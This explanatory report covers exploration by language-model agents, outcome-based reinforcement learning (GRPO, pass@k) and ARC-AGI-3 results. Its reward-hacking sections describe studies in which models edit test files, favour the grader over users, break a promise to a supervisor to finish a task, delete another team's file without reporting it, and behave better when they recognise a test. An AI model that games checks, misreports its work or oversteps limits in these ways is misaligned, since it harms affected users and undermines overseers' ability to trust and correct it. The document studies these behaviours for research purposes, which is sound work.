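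A prior can't explain Gemma's behaviour, because a button's colour carries no information about its payoff. The short game is a better justification for leaving buttons untried. The buttons' averages were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of six has an expected average of 0.86 and the best of ten 0.91. If the model could read each average from a single press, trying the last four buttons would gain less than one point over the whole game. With twenty buttons, the larger models had lower regret after 50 steps than UCB, which uses 20 steps to try every button once. But single presses were often unreliable. In the medium-noise setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of averages, so a model that settled early could easily be following a lucky result.

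Developers can also combine a model's prior with an explicit rule for exploring. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, had Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models predict each option's payoff several times, and used the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty bonus. This worked best when payoffs depended on the meaning of a text, but a conventional bandit algorithm did better when payoffs were a simple function of numbers. Conventional algorithms given text as numerical vectors also matched or beat the language models in many cases, at a fraction of the cost.

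### Newer models with a limited budget

Prior knowledge can make exploration unnecessary. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to search for the best variant of a protein called GB1, using published data. In 11 of 20 runs, it named the best variant in the first round. Four random picks from the working variants would include the best one 0.035% of the time. The model had probably memorised the data, so for their main tests Karim and Keon scrambled the letters that stand for the protein's building blocks and added an artificial problem with the same format.

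Each agent had 60 measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, of which only 7% worked at all. Measurements were slightly noisy, so the agent could use each one to try a new candidate or to re-test a promising one. At the end it picked one candidate, and its score was that candidate's true value, up to a maximum of 8.76. For comparison, a simple program tried small random changes to its best candidate so far and re-tested that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

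| Agent | Re-tests, artificial problem | Final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial problem, every model picked a slightly worse candidate than the simple program did. The differences were far larger on GB1, where the best candidates are so far apart in value that a single measurement usually ranks them correctly and re-tests are mostly a waste. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, did about as well on GB1 as the program.

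Unlike the models that re-tested most, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as widely as the program on the artificial problem. But in 78% of runs it had measured its final pick only once, and that result may have been lucky.

Noise doesn't fully explain the heavy re-testing. In a separate check, Karim and Keon told Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 that measurements were exact, so repeating one would reveal nothing. The models still spent 24%, 45% and 56% of their measurements on repeats. Giving them a summary of past results, which had helped GPT-4 in 2024, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, but a list of ten untried candidates reduced it sharply. On GB1, the list also raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. Without it, they had tested on average only four and two different candidates per run, respectively.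 As with Gemma's buttons, the models did better when something else supplied the options to try.

Switching reasoning on for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the share of re-tests by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the final picks got worse because the new candidates were poor. On the artificial problem, a small network that Karim and Keon trained from scratch on problems of the same type picked better candidates than all five language models.

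Models stronger than these may explore better. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery on a limited budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. However, the scores don't measure exploration separately from other skills.

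## What does training on outcomes teach a model?

An agent that tries an unfamiliar supplier can use what it learns for the rest of the session. Developers also have models try things during training, on a far larger scale, and change the models' weights according to the results. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that there are about a million practice environments, and judges that this reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than the earlier training on text. The model Beam, for example, trained on text for just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then spent four weeks on 10,500 chips making more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

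### From eight attempts to one update

The easiest tasks to train on are those whose results a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. The checker gives an attempt a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training.

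A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. It repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because the software draws tokens at random.
2. The checker gives each attempt its reward.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the others in its group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
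4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in the other attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

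This works because of an identity about the average reward, which is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible attempts y. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts, so the program can estimate it from a sample without knowing how the checker works. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but it can make the estimate less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts:

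| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The training program strongly reinforces a rare success, but a group of attempts with no success gives it no basis for changing the model. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore compares this kind of training to a bandit problem with sparse rewards, in which the main difficulty is exploration.

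The checker evaluates the outcome of each attempt, and the training program changes the weights. The model takes no part in judging its attempts, so it can improve greatly without being able to tell why an attempt succeeded.

### One score for every token

Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, even though an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) criticises this uniform treatment because tokens play different roles in a chain of reasoning. Suppose the buying agent reads the suppliers' delivery records, converts all the prices into euros and back, and then orders from the right supplier. Reading the records led to the right choice and the conversion was useless, but training makes both more likely. Like the model-free learner that credits the slow supplier for the fast supplier's van, the program rewards whatever came before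 the good result.

Over many attempts, the pushes on the useless step cancel on average. If half of all attempts include the conversion, it should appear in about half of the successes and half of the failures. In a single group, the pushes often don't cancel. For example, both successes and three of the six failures might include the conversion, which gives it a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7. The program needs a great many attempts to average out such accidents, and it needs even more when the attempts are longer.

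Developers can get a more precise signal by restarting the model from points within an attempt. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time from the beginning, 75% once it has read the delivery records, and still 75% after the conversion. Reading the records then gets a credit of 0.50, and the conversion gets 0. Measuring this takes several extra runs for every point. Developers can use less compute by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point. The PPO method does this, and OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A person or a second model can also grade each step of the reasoning, but the model being trained can then learn to write steps that merely look good to the grader.

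Recent systems also get token-by-token guidance from teacher models. Developers train several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code. A single student model then makes its own attempts, and the specialists' probabilities show how likely they would have been to write each token. Lambert names DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as users of this method. This gives the student more information about where it went wrong, but the specialists still had to learn from outcomes.

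### New ability or better odds?

Training on outcomes can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it creates new abilities or just makes existing ones reliable. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once.

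Take a model with two problems. Training raises its chance on the first from 30% to 80% and lowers its chance on the second from 5% to 0.1%, perhaps because it now always tries the approach that suits the first:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 17.5% | 40% |
| 64 attempts | 98% | 53% |

The trained model is far better than its base model (the same model before reinforcement learning) with one attempt and far worse with 64. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, with trained models outperforming their base models when given few attempts but doing worse when given many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models succeeded with. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Learning from a stronger teacher model did add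 new patterns of reasoning.

Researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve no matter how many times it tried. On this view, earlier studies had stopped training too soon.

The evidence from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 training steps. Success on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper presents this as decisive evidence that training sharpens ability without expanding it. But the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19, and the training was about a tenth as long as ProRL's.

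Pass@k also has a weakness, because a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model's high score over very many attempts may partly reflect such guesses.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new composite skills by improving the simple steps they consist of. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and has only a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. This can look like a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

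A curriculum could make use of this effect by having the model practise on solvable problems before harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests asking whether the model can already produce good attempts. If it occasionally does, reward only has to make them more common. But when such attempts practically never occur, reward alone can't help, and the model needs search, interaction with an environment or new information to produce them. On this account, a training run can create abilities, but it does so through the whole system rather than the reward by itself. This fits the Sokoban agent, which learned to plan by playing.

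Training can change a model's weights in a surprisingly simple way. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a single dominant component of the weight update recovers over 99% of the gain in performance. This held across eight models and seven algorithms. The component also grows in a nearly straight line, so early training largely predicts the final update. This regularity would be less surprising if training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. But it doesn't rule out new abilities, because a small change in weights can have large effects on behaviour.

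The dispute matters less for deliberation than it may seem. GRPO works much like the idealised learner in Hanna and Corrado's proof, which learns to think only where thinking already helps. If the buying agent compares both suppliers in some attempts, and those attempts pass more often than the rest of their group, GRPO makes comparing more likely. The update doesn't depend on whether the comparison is in the written reasoning or only in the activations, or on whether a fixed habit of picking the slow supplier would have earned the same reward.

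### What the checker rewards

A checker can also reward something that its developers didn't intend. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts any list and test it on five lists. A program that sorts correctly and one that just prints the five expected answers both get a reward of 1 and the same advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says this kind of training can fail only through solutions that pass the check without being correct. Researchers call exploiting a check in this way reward hacking.

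A model may cheat on tests out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests so that the software skips them, without thinking about reward. Or it may represent the grader (whatever scores its work), predict what the grader will reward, and act accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from a well-behaved one because both do the same things.

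Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the lever test with the well-fed rat. They changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader rewarding one style of code and users preferring another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how any AI model had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

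A model that learns only that graders reward a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The researchers solved this problem, which arose in earlier trials, by giving graders and users opposite preferences. They also avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

They measured the result as a difference in log odds. If R is the share of programs in which the model uses a given style, then

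gap = logit R(grader wants the style, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). With shares of 70% and 30%, for example, the gap is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.69. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader instead, perhaps because the original model already did.

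### Four stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in every combination, and trained 36 versions of each checkpoint. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the later checkpoints weren't just responding more strongly to anything in the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

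A second experiment pitted honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete a programming task. It broke its promise in the following share of about 300 runs per condition:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
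| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. Training had evidently already led it to put the task first, and the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they said the grader valued honesty. The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

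The late checkpoint changed its action when its belief about the outcome changed, without first earning or losing any reward under the new belief. This is evidence against a fixed habit, because a model that had simply learned to use every available tool would have broken its promise equally often under both beliefs.

It is less clear whether the model weighed honesty against reward. In one run, it recalled in its reasoning text that the leadership would count any broken commitment as a failure, considered how its work would probably be graded, and decided to break the promise. In another run, on a choice between single and double quotation marks, it recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so it had no conflict to weigh. The researchers picked both examples by hand. Their definition of reward-seeking requires only that a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour,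 so a model can meet it without weighing reward against anything else.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore affected the model's behaviour, which a valuation must do to pass the fourth test for deliberation. Monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's activations revealed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

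Models trained to cheat also respond more to beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research rewarded gpt-oss-120b for passing unit tests, and it learned to edit the test files. The average difference in coding style between the two beliefs then rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. When Redwood trained Kimi K2.5 the same way, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents mentioned none of the tricks that the models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than those tricks.

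The o3 results come from a single run, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released because the model tested had no safety training. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their training recipe many times, warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the documents did not affect its beliefs enough.

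### Why varied training might favour the grader

If only some training runs produce reward-seeking, developers need to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Højmark and colleagues likewise point out that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

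Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only in that environment and a general strategy of pleasing the grader can each earn reward on every attempt, so whichever is more common at the start has the advantage. If developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward on only 100 attempts, while the general strategy can still earn it on all 10,000.

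*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis in a toy model. Enough variety there makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however improbable it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

The argument applies equally to other general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully and doing what they ask. Reward-seeking does better than honest work only where the checker accepts something the instructions forbid. Variety should therefore be less of a problem if developers can keep faulty checkers out of the training environments, although some faults will probably remain in a set of a million environments.

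### How often agents cheat

Tests of recent agents show that cheating is common but far from inevitable. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan provides the broadest comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

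| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning is standard for such agents, so it alone can't explain a spread this wide. The differences may come from the training environments, the quality of the checkers or later safety training, but the cause can't be identified from the scores. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, whereas GPT-6.2 Sol scored among the lowest on Gray Swan's test in November. The two tests use different tasks, so the figures don't measure how much OpenAI's models improved.

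A cheating rate also doesn't show why an agent cheated. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. It may have weighed the other team's loss against completing the task, or it may never have considered the other team. A low rate is equally ambiguous, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

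Experiments that vary the consequences of cheating provide better evidence about whether models weigh those consequences. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

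In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected". An agent that cheats purely for the expected reward should not copy a cheat that it knows fails. Copying it anyway looks more like imitation, which training on text would produce, though the label did make some difference. An agent might also try a rejected cheat because it expects a less careful reviewer next time.

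## Can they work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it?

The agents in Vaid's study cheated far more often after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Their context had changed, though their weights had not. An agent's context can include everything it has done and seen in a session. If a buying agent's context lists 40 past deliveries, the model can work out each supplier's record and order accordingly. Whether it does so depends on how it was trained to use such a history.

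### Learning with fixed weights

In 2022, Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer to continue records of another algorithm's learning (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*). They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many small tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room, and recorded all its attempts as it improved. The transformer was trained to predict each action in these records from the actions, observations and rewards before it. On a new task, it wandered at first, then improved from one attempt to the next with its weights unchanged, because the records it had learned to continue usually showed improvement. It needed fewer attempts than the original algorithm. The method worked only if the context covered several attempts, since a single attempt shows little improvement.

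An imitator of experts goes wrong when the experts know something that the records leave out, as in the game with the prize and the frog. Imitating a learner avoids this problem because the learner's choices depend on its past results, which the record contains. A network that imitates a learner therefore also picks up how it explores. Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to name the best action from a record of earlier play (*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). It ended up exploring much as Thompson sampling does.

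Ordinary language models don't get this special training, but they may learn something similar from text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. They found patterns in its activations that closely matched the prediction error of model-free learning. By intervening on these patterns, they showed that the model used them to estimate the value of actions. So a model can carry out something like a model-free update in its activations.

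These early tasks were tiny, and the network received an explicit reward to learn from. Researchers now test general-purpose models on games in which the player also has to work out the goal.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the main test of this kind, a set of games with the same name. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine its lessons with new mechanics. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

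The Foundation lists four abilities that the games require:

- exploration, or obtaining information by acting
- modelling, or turning what the player has seen into rules that predict what will happen
- goal-setting, or working out which future state is worth reaching
- planning and execution, or finding a path to that state and correcting it when something unexpected happens

Goal-setting sets ARC-AGI-3 apart from the planning tests and bandit problems, where the researchers stated the goal.

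Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person in the middle of the ranking completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

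S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. The ranking includes only people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. The Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing it would earn just 4%. A low score can therefore come from a few levels played well or from many played wastefully.

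Luck contributes little, because the designers accepted a game only if a program pressing keys at random for a million steps failed to beat any level after the tutorial. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can do as much of both as its operator is willing to pay for.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored 0.5% or less. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize staff read 160 of the two models' replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found, among other failures, that a model could solve a level without learning how the game worked. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score on 30 June was still only 1.5%.

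The jump came with GPT-6 Astra, whose results ARC Prize published on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
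| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It must have learned a great deal from its first few actions in each game, because a player that doesn't know what the keys do could be this efficient only by luck.

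The Foundation also runs a competition for open-source systems, which play without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Part of the rise may come from training before the session. The Foundation explains how developers could generate and solve millions of puzzles resembling a benchmark, then train a model on the solutions. It believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' standard numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder. But a model that had practised a lot on similar games would know which experiments to try first. It would still have to work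 out the rules of a new game, so the practice would improve its learning within a session rather than replace it.

### What the harness keeps

Before GPT-6 appeared, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one game, so the harness would drop the start of that level before a model reached the end.

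OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories (which it calls compaction) instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the interface that has these settings and recommends it in the same article. The comparison is still informative because it tests whether the model uses what it has learned, much like deleting a buying agent's notes and repeating the order. The model played worse without its earlier reasoning and part of its history, so it had been relying on what it learned during the game.

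*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026, *The Next Web*) argues that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% because of the software around the model. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to the widespread comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses.

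The objection to that comparison is correct, but the harness can't explain most of the progress. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Even with both of OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, less than GPT-6 Astra scored on the hidden games without those settings. The provider adapter also adds no knowledge of the games. It gives the model back its own earlier work, as ChatGPT does for ordinary users. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on notes would also play worse.

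The score from the provider adapter is therefore the better guide to what the model can learn in a session under normal conditions. The standard harness treats all providers alike, but its score partly reflects how well a model writes notes to itself.

Some harnesses contribute more than memory. The Foundation had researchers build harnesses with access to three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without that harness. The Foundation concludes that the harness contained human insight into particular kinds of games, and it keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

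Once a harness gives a model a workable memory, further changes to the harness may matter less. In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), agents play a game and then write a program that recreates it. Across three harnesses, the choice of harness explained less than 2% of the variation in a model's scores, while the choice of game explained 87% to 88%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its best harness scored about 15 points below GPT-6.1 Sol with its worst.

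### Writing rules and testing them

Agents that keep their own files leave a record of how they work out a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading competition systems, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent writes down a hypothesis about the game's rules and tests it with a short batch of actions. It then records whether the hypothesis was confirmed or ruled out and saves any scripts it can reuse. The agent still has these files when its context fills up and it has to start a new one. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training of its weights on the test games and no learned policy for exploring.

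Short batches of moves make failures easier to interpret. If the third of three moves has an unexpected effect, the agent has few possible causes to consider, whereas after thirty moves made without checking the results, it may have many. The agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) must also attach a prediction to every batch, so each one works as an experiment. In one game, partway through a stored plan of 42 actions, the agent compared twenty frames from the game with its own model to check that the plan was still valid. It went on to complete all six levels.

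Other agents write their rules as a program. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent identifies the objects in each frame and records what every action did to them.
2. It writes code that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The code has to reproduce everything recorded so far.
3. It searches through the code's predictions for a sequence of actions that would reach the supposed goal. This costs no actions in the game.
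4. It carries out the plan, stops as soon as a prediction fails, and uses the failure to correct the code.

In reinforcement learning terms, this is model-based control, with a language model writing the model of the environment. The agent clearly acts on its world model, because the code that predicts the outcomes also selects the plan. Whether an agent does so is much harder to establish by examining activations.

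OPINE-World also calculates what to try next. For each kind of object and action, it counts the tests so far (n) and how often the most common result occurred (m), and assigns the priority

1 − m / (1 + n)

Suppose the agent has been pushing red blocks:

| Tests so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| 1 push, the block moved | 0.50 |
| 10 pushes, the block moved every time | 0.09 |
| 10 pushes, the block moved 5 times | 0.55 |

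Like the bonus in the UCB rule, the priority is high for an action the agent has hardly tried. It is also high when the action's results are mixed. The method assumes the game contains no chance, so mixed results mean the agent has overlooked a condition. For example, the block may move only while a certain door is open.

On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% with this system and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%. Removing the part that tracks uncertainty lowered performance by about 20 points. Courtis and colleagues compare these results with 1.5% and 0.5% for the models alone, but those figures are close to the models' official scores on the hidden games, which are harder. The comparison probably overstates the gain, but the difference between the sets seems to explain only a small part of the gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores on the two sets were 13.3% and 7.8%.

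Writing rules as code helps most when a level has many possible arrangements to check. *Schema* (2026) compares two agents on a level with rules about how pieces connect. The agent that kept its rules in prose went over them repeatedly and needed 1,219 actions. The agent with executable rules listed the arrangements that satisfied them and needed 279. Planning ahead also saved actions, because a program that fits every observation so far doesn't by itself give an efficient sequence of moves.

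Models don't reliably test their rules unless something makes them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) found in May that its agent could write useful programs but was unreliable at exploring and comparing alternatives. In November, *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) reported that a compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next states rules but doesn't test them. Frieder used the same model, which suggests that the testing in that work came partly from Frieder's system.

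An agent can complete a level without learning what the goal was. If a level ends when the player's piece reaches a yellow square at the right-hand edge, the goal could be the square or the edge. An agent that doesn't test which it was may enter the next level with the wrong rule. It can also carry over a number that no longer applies. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) identifies this as the most damaging error in its agent's scripts.

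### Why the bandit results look so much worse

The bandit studies describe agents that settle early on one option and hardly try the rest, while GPT-6 Astra explores unknown games with fewer actions than most people. The most obvious difference is the age of the models. In the same games, frontier models' scores rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September under ARC Prize's harness. None of the bandit experiments included GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how well it would do on a bandit task with ten coloured buttons. The protein study hints at an improvement, since GPT-6.1 Sol wasted fewer measurements on repeats than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

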